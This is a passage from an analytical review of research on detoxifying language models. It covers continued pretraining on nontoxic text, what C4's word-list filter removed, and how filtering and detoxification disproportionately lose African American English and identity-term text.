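with 25 continuations, compared with 0.23 for further training on nontoxic text. On toxic prompts, 0.49 would become 0.81, compared with 0.59. Since risk varies between prompts, these are upper limits, and PPLM's true values lie somewhere between them and the values in the table. The 2020 results thus cannot establish which method was better.

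Liu and colleagues compared PPLM with further training on nontoxic text, using GPT-2 Large and 25 continuations for every method. On nontoxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.520 for the unchanged model, 0.518 with PPLM and 0.360 after the further training. PPLM no longer had an advantage and had almost no effect.

The number of continuations explains only part of this, because it could have raised PPLM's 2020 value to 0.37 at most. Gehman and colleagues had also run PPLM on a medium-sized GPT-2 and let it choose only among the ten most probable tokens at each step. With the other methods, they sampled from the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which often includes many more tokens. Liu and colleagues used that wider sampling for PPLM too, and tested it on only 1,000 prompts. They also had to retrain its classifier for the larger model, so a poorly fitted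 classifier is another possible reason for its failure.

*DExperts* also tests whether human labels select better training text than Perspective's lowest scores do. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Its toxicity probability was 0.464, worse than the 0.360 it reached when trained on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored least toxic. This may be because the comments come from arguments, even when nobody finds them toxic, while the web documents are much blander. If so, much of the method's success depends on how extreme the selection is.

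Liu and colleagues' own method runs a copy of the model trained on toxic comments alongside the original and lowers the score of each token that the toxic copy favours. Using the toxic copy alone reduced the toxicity probability to 0.191, and adding a copy trained on nontoxic comments reduced it to 0.128. Using toxic text as negative examples reduced toxicity much more than leaving it out of a second phase of pretraining, but it requires running two or three models for every token.

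### What the second phase did to the model's predictions

To check whether training on nontoxic text had made GPT-2 worse at modeling language, Gehman and colleagues measured its perplexity on held-out text from its own corpus. Perplexity rose about 3%, from 18.04 to 18.57. They concluded that the reduction in toxicity did not come at the expense of the model's quality.

But the copy trained on toxic text had almost the same perplexity, 18.53. It produced at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted tries 93% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained on nontoxic text. Perplexity is an average over a large amount of ordinary text, so large changes in a small part of the text can barely affect it. If the whole 3% increase came from 5% of the tokens, perplexity on those tokens would have risen by 78%.

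The second phase made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting even nontoxic text, with perplexity on the nontoxic part of the held-out text rising from 20.25 to 20.79. The strict cut-off is again the likely reason, since most nontoxic web documents are unlike the least toxic 2%.

Liu and colleagues instead used a larger GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the text that each model wrote. Further training raised it from 25.45 to 31.21, or by 23%. Perplexity can rise because text is less coherent or because it is about less common things, and the measure does not separate the two. Some of Gehman and colleagues' samples are incoherent. Given an opening about what male mussels spit, the unchanged GPT-2 continued with something obscene, and the detoxified model wrote that they spit "at female mosquitoes".

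### Can a model forget its pretraining?

The detoxified model still produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggested that it had not fully forgotten toxic text because it may have memorised some of the toxicity, or because toxic examples may stand out in training and be harder to unlearn than others.

The remaining toxicity is only limited evidence of lasting memory, because the second phase was short and a longer one might have removed more. Perspective also probably misclassified some harmless continuations as toxic. If it wrongly flagged 0.3% of them, the toxicity probability would be 0.07 even for a model that never wrote anything toxic. The detoxified model's toxicity probability without a prompt was 0.09, so errors at that rate could account for much of it, but they would explain little of the 0.59 on toxic prompts.

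A better test is to look inside the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* for a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the nontoxic one relative to the toxic one. In GPT-2 medium, they found stored vectors that make swear words and insults more likely when the preceding text activates them. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, yet these vectors hardly changed. Small shifts throughout the model made the text activate the vectors less often, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by making the vectors easier to activate again.

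Continued pretraining has a different objective, so it may change the model in other ways. But detoxification often seems fragile. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, describe earlier methods based on fine-tuning as superficial edits that a little further training undoes. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that safety-trained models also returned quickly to their pretraining distribution when later training opposed the safety training.

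In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that forgetting in continued pretraining is concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that the new corpus rarely contains. An output embedding is the vector that a model uses to compute one token's score. The finding fits the formula for the training step, which only ever pushes down the score of a token that never appears in the new text. They did not study toxicity, but their finding offers a clue to what a second phase changes, because swear words are the kind of token that the least toxic 2% of the web would lack.

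If toxicity fades in this way, the model should lose swear words and slurs more readily than hostility expressed in ordinary words. "Your kind ruins every town" consists of tokens that nontoxic documents use constantly, so training would keep reinforcing their embeddings. Classifiers such as Perspective rely heavily on swear words, so a lower score caused by less swearing could overstate how much hostility has decreased. No experiment described here tests this directly.

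GPT-2 small was the largest version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues had the resources to use. GPT-3, which came out the same year as their study, had about 1,400 times as many parameters. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that continued pretraining on a new domain caused only low to moderate forgetting, and marginally less in larger models. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On nontoxic prompts, the implied rate of toxic continuations fell by about 39% for GPT-2 Large, compared with 60% for GPT-2 small, although the two papers used different samples of prompts and scored them at different times. If larger models retain more of their pretraining, GPT-2 small was easier to detoxify with this method, which depends on forgetting.

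## The 2021 audit of what the C4 word list removed

The word list removed 30 million documents from C4, and Raffel and colleagues did not describe what those documents contained. Dodge and colleagues described them in 2021, after making a version of C4 without the word list and examining the documents that appeared only in that version.

### What the removed pages were about

There were too many documents to read, about 30 million, so Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 at random and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. The software first gave each word in a document a TF-IDF weight, which was higher the more often the word occurred in that document and lower the more documents contained it. A word like "the" therefore counts for almost nothing, while "dosage" counts for a lot. The k-means algorithm then grouped documents with similar weights.

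Sixteen of the 50 groups were largely sexual and held 31% of the sampled documents. Other groups covered science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is representative, about 9 million of the 30 million removed documents belong to the sexual groups and 21 million to the others.

Most entries on the list concern sex, but fewer than a third of the removed documents were in sexual groups, because a single match was enough to delete a page. A page on breastfeeding will probably mention nipples, a court report may use the word "rape", and a long thread about a video game would be deleted if one player swore.

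Some of the 21 million were harmful. Dodge and colleagues mention groups of hate speech but don't give their size. A group's label describes only its typical document, so a furious rant about a game would probably be grouped with the gaming pages, and some pages in the sexual groups may have been sex education. With a sample of 100,000, the random error on the 31% is about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels. The grouping is good evidence that most of what the list removed was not sexual, but much weaker evidence of how much was worth keeping.

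### Identity mentions

Dodge and colleagues next searched for 22 patterns that match the names of groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each pattern they measured how strongly a mention went together with removal, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two events x and y, this is

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the share of documents in which both occur, and p(x) p(y) is the share we would expect if they were unrelated.

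Suppose that a filter removes 80 of 1,000 documents and that 20 of the 1,000 mention some group. If removal were unrelated to mentioning the group, the filter would remove about 1.6 of those 20. If it actually removes 8, the PMI in base 2 is log₂(8/1.6) = log₂ 5, or about 2.3. Dividing the removal rate among documents that mention the group (40%) by the overall removal rate (8%) gives the same ratio of 5. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means that the filter removes such documents less often than average. Since the list removed about 7.6% of all documents, the highest possible PMI was log₂(1/0.076), or about 3.7, which a term would reach only if the list removed every document containing it.

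The terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest values, and terms for race and ethnicity had lower ones. Since "gay" and "lesbian" are apparently not on the list, other words on these pages must have triggered the deletions. Several of the harmless pages that Dodge and colleagues found among the deleted ones were about same-sex marriage or dating, and the "sex" in "same-sex" is enough for a match.

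The presence of "heterosexual" in this group suggests that the list filters out pages that discuss any sexual orientation. This still affects gay people more, because writers rarely describe a married man and woman as heterosexual but often describe two married men as gay or as a same-sex couple.

Mentions of sexual orientation may be more strongly associated with removal than mentions of race partly because of the search patterns. The patterns for "black" and "white" also match colours, so pages about white paint or black shoes weaken any association between racial terms and removal. "Gay" and "lesbian" seldom have another meaning, so their results are less affected by this problem.

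Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be "non-offensive or non-sexual", which presumably means neither offensive nor sexual. These percentages are consistent with 50 pages for each word (11 and 18 pages, respectively). For samples of that size, the 95% intervals are about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

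By this count, 78% of the removed "lesbian" pages and 64% of the removed "gay" pages were offensive or sexual. Restoring them all would bring back about 3.5 such pages for every harmless one that mentions "lesbian", and about 1.8 for "gay". Many of the sexual pages are presumably pornography, and a model trained on text where "lesbian" appears mostly in pornography would learn to continue the word with pornographic text. But a model could learn other uses of the word from the harmless pages. Whether the list made the remaining mix better or worse depends on how many harmless pages it left in, which Dodge and colleagues don't report.

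### Removal rates by dialect

The largest disparity was between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each document was in African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English (WAE) or an "other" category, then assigned the document to the most likely category. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

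| Category | Removed by the list | Share of C4 | Implied share before the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% | about 97% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% | about 2% |

The list removed documents classed as AAE at nearly seven times the rate of those classed as WAE, a difference of 36 percentage points. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since the four removal rates average about 6.3% when weighted by category size, while the totals for the two versions of the corpus imply about 7.6%. This mismatch is small compared with the difference between the AAE and WAE rates.

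Document length doesn't seem to explain the disparity either. The filter deletes long documents more often, but AAE documents tend to be shorter. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared web documents that the same model confidently classed as AAE or WAE and found that the AAE ones were about a third shorter on average. So the listed words must be more common in documents classed as AAE, and how much that matters depends on what the model detects.

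### What the dialect model detects

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model from 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with their location attached. They used each tweet's location to find its census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people there. The model has one table of word frequencies for each of these four categories and treats every tweet as a mixture of them. Fitting starts from the demographic make-up of the places an author tweets from, then adjusts the mixtures and the tables to match the words in the tweets.

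The African American table captured features that linguists associate with AAE. "Iont" (I don't) and "talmbout" (talking about) were more than 800 times as frequent in it as in the other tables. Users whose language the model aligned with African Americans used habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", about 12 times as often in their tweets as white-aligned users did.

The model uses only individual words and ignores their order. Dodge and colleagues measured dialect rather than authors' identities because they considered guessing identities infeasible and ethically questionable. A Black author's article in standard English therefore counts as WAE, so the 42% is not an estimate of how much writing by Black authors the list removed.

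The result for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable than the one for AAE. Blodgett and colleagues found that Spanish words had collected in the "Asian" table instead of the Hispanic one. They were so unsure what these two tables represented that they limited their own analysis to the other two.

Classifying pages by single words may also produce part of the result. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which used the same model, points out that a tweet can score high because it contains many words exclusive to the African American table. Blodgett and colleagues had found respelled swear words among the terms most typical of that table. If some words on the blocklist are also typical of it, a single word can cause both the model to class a page as AAE and the filter to delete it. The filter would still be deleting AAE pages, but because of their swearing, and an AAE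 page without swear words would be no more likely to be deleted than a similar page in standard English.

Deas and colleagues provide a test of this. They ran the dialect model on both versions of C4 and counted 447,032 AAE documents without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. They also used a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All 17 were less frequent in the AAE documents that remained after filtering. If the model had mostly been mistaking swearing for AAE, the deleted documents should have contained fewer of these constructions than the remaining ones. The list therefore removed writing in the dialect, though the exact rate is uncertain.

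Song lyrics account for only part of the loss. Deas and colleagues found sequences of eight tokens from published hip-hop lyrics in nearly 15% of the AAE documents before filtering and in 12% afterwards. By those figures, the list removed about half of the documents with these matches and about 35% of the rest. Some of the rest will also contain lyrics, since no collection of lyrics is complete.

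The dialect labels are often wrong. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAE judge 1,054 of the texts. The speakers saw features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 of being AAE, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Only about 60,000 C4 documents had a probability of 0.5 or more. Most of the documents counted as AAE fell below that, and were counted because AAE was the most likely of four categories.

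C4's true share of AAE may therefore be well below 0.07%, although the model also fails to detect AAE in pages that are mostly in standard English. The removal rate is more reliable than the share, because the same mislabelling affects the counts before and after filtering. The rate would be seriously wrong only if the list removed text mislabelled as AAE at a very different rate from real AAE.

### Where the African American English went missing

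The word list can't be the main reason AAE makes up so little of C4. AAE accounts for 0.07% of the corpus's 365 million documents, or about 256,000. If these are the 58% that survived the list, there were about 440,000 before filtering, which is only 0.11% of the original 395 million documents. The later count by Deas and colleagues gives the same share.

Without the word list, about one C4 document in 900 would have been in African American English (AAE), instead of one in 1,400. If a representative sample of English writing contained 1% AAE, a figure chosen only for illustration, then everything that happened before the list was applied would have reduced the share by a factor of nine, and the list would have reduced it by a further factor of 1.6.

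Much of the earlier reduction may have nothing to do with filters. Blodgett and colleagues note that dialects such as AAE have existed mainly in speech, and that people who speak one often write in standard English. Patents and news articles, which are among C4's largest sources, also contain far less dialect than conversations on social media. RedPajama-v2, a relatively lightly filtered collection of web text, is only about 0.18% AAE in the sample that Deas and colleagues examined.

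C4's language check is another possible cause. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular detector, langid.py, on tweets from 2014. It classified 97% of strongly white-aligned tweets as English but only 80% of strongly AAE ones. Nearly all the rejected tweets they checked by hand were in English. C4 used a different detector, and most web pages are much longer than tweets, so the size of the effect in C4 is unknown. Even a gap as large as the one on Twitter would have lowered the AAE share only from about 0.13% to 0.11%.

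C4's punctuation and length filters probably did more damage, because informal posts and song lyrics often lack full stops. Dodge and colleagues had a version of the corpus without these filters, but they reported dialect figures only for the versions with and without the word list. Their results therefore don't distinguish text the other filters removed from text that was never in the crawl.

The list still made the problem worse by removing 42% of a very small amount of AAE text, which left even less to learn from. But even without the list, AAE would have been rare in C4, and making it common would have required adding text from other sources.

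### The argument against word lists

Dodge and colleagues call the deletions an allocational harm, meaning that a system benefits some groups less than others. They contrast this with a representational harm, in which a system portrays a group badly. They argue that models trained on the filtered corpus will perform poorly on text by and about minorities, who will then benefit less from tools such as machine translation and search.

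Dodge and colleagues did not train models on the two versions to test this. A corpus with 0.11% AAE might produce a model that handles the dialect almost as badly as one with 0.07%. The case is stronger for words on the list, which are almost absent from C4. They note that T5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, took its English vocabulary from C4, so it has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

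The harm also depends on what a model is for. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in standard English. People may want a model to understand AAE without wanting it to write in AAE, but even to understand the dialect, a model needs examples of it. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more AAE without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy or spread caricatures of the dialect.

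Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that several steps affect whose writing reaches a language model, and that each favours people who are already well represented. Some people have less access to the internet, and harassment drives others off the large platforms. The forums these people set up attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters such as C4's word list then delete part of what remains. The figures for AAE fit this account, since most of the scarcity arose before the list was applied.

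Bender and colleagues give the word "twink" as an example of what the list blocks. They argue that suppressing such words reduces the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. Suppressing them also removes text in which people reclaim slurs or describe their own identities positively. They concede that the list may effectively remove pornography, including the stereotypes in its language, and some kinds of hate speech.

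Bender and colleagues give no counts for this claim, and the audit's counts are only indirect evidence because they cover pages that mention gay people, which gay people didn't necessarily write. The two papers are also not fully independent, since the observation about "twink" came from William Agnew, who also worked on the audit. The way the filter works is the best support for the claim. It removes every page that contains a listed word, so a community that uses such a word in ordinary conversation loses all of those pages, even when the conversation is friendly.

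According to an essay in Startwords, a publication of Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, the list also excludes discussions of the words on it, including direct critiques. It removes a page that quotes a slur to explain why it hurts people, just as it removes pages that use the slur as an insult.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web corpora with word lists. Their evidence shows convincingly that this list deleted a lot of harmless text and affected some groups much more than others. It does not show that no filtering would be better, since millions of the deleted pages were pornographic and most of the removed pages in their sample that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian" were offensive or sexual. Their recommendation therefore leaves open what should replace the list.

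Bender and colleagues propose choosing carefully what to put into a corpus, instead of collecting everything and trying to remove the bad parts. That would directly address the shortage of AAE, but it would limit a corpus to what its builders can document, a limit Bender and colleagues accept.

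## What detoxified models lost on minority English and identity terms, 2021

Dodge and colleagues showed what the word list removed from C4, but they didn't train a model on what remained. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 and measured how well it still handled AAE and harmless text about minorities. Suchin Gururangan and Maarten Sap, two of the researchers, had also worked on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

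### One model, four methods

Xu and colleagues detoxified the medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways, one of which was continued pretraining on nontoxic text. Gehman and colleagues had taken such text from the web documents with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores, while Xu and colleagues used Civil Comments, about 1.8 million reader comments from news sites that Jigsaw published in 2019 with toxicity labels from human annotators. They discarded comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, so the nontoxic part contained only comments that fewer than 10% had called toxic.

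The other three methods act during generation, using models trained on the same comments to recognize toxic text. PPLM shifts the language model's internal activations. GeDi combines GPT-2's next-token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the comments. Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier rates least toxic.

The first test measured perplexity on existing tweets. Groenwold and colleagues had published pairs of tweets with the same content, one in AAE and one in WAE. Xu and colleagues used the toxic WAE tweets, the nontoxic WAE tweets, and the AAE equivalents of the nontoxic ones. They added 1,000 nontoxic tweets that contained at least one of 26 identity words, such as "lesbian", "trans", "Mexican" or "Muslims". The table gives the perplexity on each set of tweets, with the calculated increase over the unchanged model in brackets. It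 omits output filtering, which doesn't change the model's probabilities.

| Tweets | GPT-2 medium | Continued pretraining | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, WAE | 70 | 222 (3.2×) | 160 (2.3×) | 202 (2.9×) |
| Nontoxic, WAE | 62 | 156 (2.5×) | 133 (2.1×) | 95 (1.5×) |
| Nontoxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (2.8×) | 425 (2.2×) | 328 (1.7×) |
| Nontoxic, identity mentions | 129 | 425 (3.3×) | 555 (4.3×) | 384 (3.0×) |

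Continued pretraining was meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic tweets, and it did, by a factor of 3.2. But it also made the model worse, by a slightly larger factor, at predicting harmless tweets that mention minorities such as gay people or Muslims.

The effect on dialect was smaller. Continued pretraining multiplied perplexity by 2.8 on the AAE tweets and by 2.5 on their WAE equivalents. These factors are the fair comparison, rather than the absolute increases of 347 and 94 points, because perplexity is exponential in the loss. Before continued pretraining, GPT-2's perplexity was already 3.1 times as high on AAE as on WAE. Continued pretraining raised that ratio to 3.5, so most of the gap came from the original pretraining.

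The larger effect on identity mentions comes from a weaker comparison. The AAE and WAE tweets have the same content, but the tweets with identity words have no matching tweets without them. The identity tweets were also harder to predict before detoxification, with a perplexity of 129 compared with 62 for nontoxic WAE tweets, so they must differ in other ways too.

### The figures for PPLM and GeDi

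The paper's best-known numbers concern other methods. PPLM raised perplexity about equally on nontoxic WAE tweets (2.1 times) and AAE tweets (2.2 times), and more on identity mentions (4.3 times).

The nearly 400-fold gap between AAE and WAE comes from GeDi at high strength. The ratio of the two perplexities was 3.1 without GeDi and rose to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and 384.5 as Xu and colleagues increased its strength. The results in the table come from a much weaker setting, with a ratio of about 3.5. Xu and colleagues write that stronger detoxification widened the gap for every method, and that longer training would widen it for continued pretraining, but they plot the trend only for GeDi.

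### What readers thought of the text

Xu and colleagues also tested the text the models generated. They used the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts, and had the models continue each prompt for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers then compared each detoxified model's continuation with one from the unchanged GPT-2, without knowing which was which. They judged which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant to the prompt and which was closer to it in style.

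Every method reduced toxicity, but crowdworkers rated the text from every method except continued pretraining as less fluent than GPT-2's. That fits how the methods work, since PPLM and GeDi interfere with the model at every token, while a model after continued pretraining generates text normally. The low rating for output filtering is harder to explain, because that method only picks from GPT-2's own continuations.

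All the detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts than on WAE prompts, especially at staying on topic. In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman and mentions being a virgin. After continued pretraining, the model completed the WAE version with the man's reaction, but completed the AAE version with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s, but my husband had".

With 50 prompts per dialect, a preference share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 to 14 points, depending on how closely the three judges agree (and assuming Xu and colleagues tried each method on every prompt). The consistent direction of the results is therefore more convincing than the size of any one difference. The paper attributes the bias in toxicity labels to crowdworkers' unfamiliarity with AAE, but it doesn't say whether any of its own crowdworkers spoke AAE.

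If the results hold, AAE speakers would have to switch to standard English for a detoxified system to understand them. Xu and colleagues also worry about stigma when a system avoids a subject, and give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### How biased labels make a model forget a dialect

Xu and colleagues trace the losses to the labels used to decide which text counts as nontoxic. Annotators who don't know AAE misread it as toxic. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at r = 0.42.

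Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of WAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in five Twitter datasets.

A correlation alone could mean that the AAE tweets really were ruder, especially since the collectors of the smaller set had searched for terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed only the instructions. Without further information, annotators said an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. That share fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and to 30.1% when they pointed to the author's likely race. So the labels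 depend partly on what annotators assume about the writer. The experiment can't establish which answers were right, because some annotators may have softened their judgements to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Identity words acquire their link with toxicity differently, and accurate labels don't prevent it. Abuse is often aimed at minorities, so their names are common in toxic comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in a Wikipedia collection but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of their test comments were toxic. If that share holds for the whole collection, the proportion of comments with "gay" that are toxic is

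0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A toxicity classifier trained on text where "gay" appears mostly in insults learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Early versions of one such classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

Filtering then removes the text labeled toxic, and a strict rule can magnify a modest bias in these labels. Suppose ten annotators judge each comment independently and a single objection excludes it. If each annotator has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless comment in WAE, 60% of such comments remain. If the chance is 15% for AAE, only 20% remain. Filtering that works correctly can still remove many uses of identity words. In Dixon and colleagues' collection, dropping every toxic comment would cut the share of comments containing "gay" from 0.5% to about 0.23%.

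An AAE spelling or construction that the selection removed almost never appears in the new text, so training lowers its probability, just as it lowers the probability of a slur.

Gehman and colleagues' version of the method, which used Perspective, would probably have caused a similar loss. According to Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 0.95. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

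### How much of the loss comes from the change of domain

The models were trained on news comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this change of domain probably explains some of the loss. It seems to explain most of the loss from continued pretraining, because the model's perplexity rose 2.5 times even on nontoxic WAE tweets, where neither toxicity nor AAE can account for the increase. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nontoxic web documents and tested it on web documents, perplexity rose by 3%.

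The paired tweets give a rough estimate of how much of the increase in loss is specific to AAE. Loss, measured as average −log p, rose by 1.03 on the AAE tweets and by 0.92 on their WAE equivalents, where bias against AAE can't be the cause. About a tenth of the increase on AAE is therefore specific to the dialect, and even that may not come from biased labels. If news comments contain little AAE, training on them would raise the model's loss on AAE however annotators labeled it.

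Some of that tenth may also be an intended effect. In the example about the man and the virgin, the AAE prompt has a reclaimed slur where the WAE version has "this guy". A detoxified model should give that slur a low probability in most contexts, so it would predict this friendly or neutral use badly even if it still modeled AAE grammar as well as before.

The domain objection is weaker for tweets that mention identity terms, where perplexity rose 3.3 times. That increase was 31% larger than on nontoxic WAE tweets. Rarer identity words can't explain the whole difference, because halving the probability of one word in a 20-token tweet raises perplexity by only about 3.5%. Either the model also became worse at predicting the words around identity terms, or these tweets are less similar to news comments.

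Training another copy of GPT-2 on a random sample of Civil Comments, including toxic ones, would have separated the effects of domain and selection, but Xu and colleagues report no such run. They argue that biased data must be the cause because four different methods showed the same bias, but all four learned from the same comments and so share the change of domain too. Welbl and colleagues provide stronger support with a similar finding for models trained on filtered C4, where there is no switch from web text to comments.

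GPT-2 medium was also a small model by the standards of 2021. Larger models may forget slightly less in continued pretraining, which would preserve more of their ability to model AAE but also more of their toxicity. The factors in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much a newer model would lose.

### Attempts to reduce the loss

Xu and colleagues propose improving the labels, either by changing the instructions to annotators, as Sap and colleagues did, or by replacing the choice between toxic and nontoxic. Either change can make labelling more expensive. They also suggest training methods that tolerate biased labels, though they consider the existing methods far from perfect.

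Such methods already existed for classifiers. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 presumably harmless Wikipedia passages to their training data, chosen to contain the identity words that occurred too often in toxic comments. This reduced the bias and barely changed overall accuracy, while adding the same number of random passages did not help. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing the cues that mark AAE. It wrongly flagged much less AAE and detected hate speech almost as well as before.

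A fairer classifier would let more AAE through, but it can't add AAE to a collection that has almost none. Dixon and colleagues' approach of adding text seems more promising for continued pretraining, because the model must keep training on the dialect and the identity words to avoid forgetting them.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to reduce the bias with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 small wrote continuations, a classifier gave less toxic ones higher scores, and training made high-scoring text more likely while penalising the model for moving too far from the original. The classifier was also trained to recognise which groups a comment mentions, which was meant to stop it from treating those mentions as toxic. On prompts about African Americans, the toxicity probability, here measured over 20 continuations,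 was 0.447 for the unchanged model, 0.248 after continued pretraining and 0.018 with their method.

They also report that continued pretraining raised perplexity by 4.5% on prompts about European Americans, 6.7% on those about African Americans and 11% on those about Latino Americans. Their own method lowered it for all three groups but raised it by 34% on prompts about religion. These figures appear to describe text that the models wrote, so they can't be compared with Xu and colleagues' perplexities on existing tweets. The prompts came from Wikipedia and mention social groups without using their dialects, so they don't test whether the method preserves AAE.

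Newer classifiers still have the problem of judging text by its wording. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems, including two current ones based on language models, on harmful and harmless sentences that look alike. The test covered eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the sentences less well than an individual native speaker did. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company, and the test compares languages rather than varieties of English. But developers who select nontoxic text with such systems would still risk discarding harmless text because it resembles abuse.

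## How much toxicity falls when text is filtered before training, 2021 to 2025

Continued pretraining starts with a model already trained on toxic text. Filtering the corpus beforehand avoids this, but measuring the benefit requires training a model from scratch on each version of the corpus. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three more strictly filtered versions of it.

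### A C4 model compared with GPT-2

Google had already filtered C4 with its word list, so a model trained on C4 without further filtering gives a first hint of how the list affects toxicity. Welbl and colleagues compared this model's results with those Gehman and colleagues had published for the smallest GPT-2. Without a prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.16 for the C4 model and 0.33 for GPT-2. With a prompt, the two models were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.44 and 0.48 on nontoxic ones.

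The C4 model rarely produced toxic text without a prompt, but prompts could elicit it almost as easily as from GPT-2. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the word list. The two corpora come from different sources, and Google applied several other filters to C4. The C4 model also has a different design and about 11 times as many parameters. Because Welbl and colleagues copied GPT-2's figures from the 2020 paper, the two models' scores may come from different versions of Perspective.

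Model size probably matters least. Gehman and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which is far larger than GPT-2 but was trained on a corpus that OpenAI designed to be similar. GPT-3's toxicity probability was 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.50 on nontoxic ones, almost the same as GPT-2's. The differences between the corpora are harder to rule out as a cause.

A clean test of the word-list filter would be to train the same model twice, once on C4 and once on the version that Dodge and colleagues released without the filter. None of the studies described here did that, although two teams ran similar tests on other corpora. Welbl and colleagues' main experiment tested a different filter, which removed documents based on their Perspective scores.

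### Removing documents by their Perspective score

Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4 for toxicity and made three filtered versions by removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These versions had 311 million, 209 million and 78 million documents, respectively. The team trained a model of the same design on each version for the same number of steps. One run took about five days on 128 Google TPUv3 cores.

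The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations. "Output filter" means that software chose among several continuations by their toxicity score.

| Training text | Documents kept | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, unchanged | 100% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| C4, scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| C4, scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
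| C4, scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| C4, unchanged, with output filter | 100% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| C4, scores up to 0.05, with output filter | 22% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

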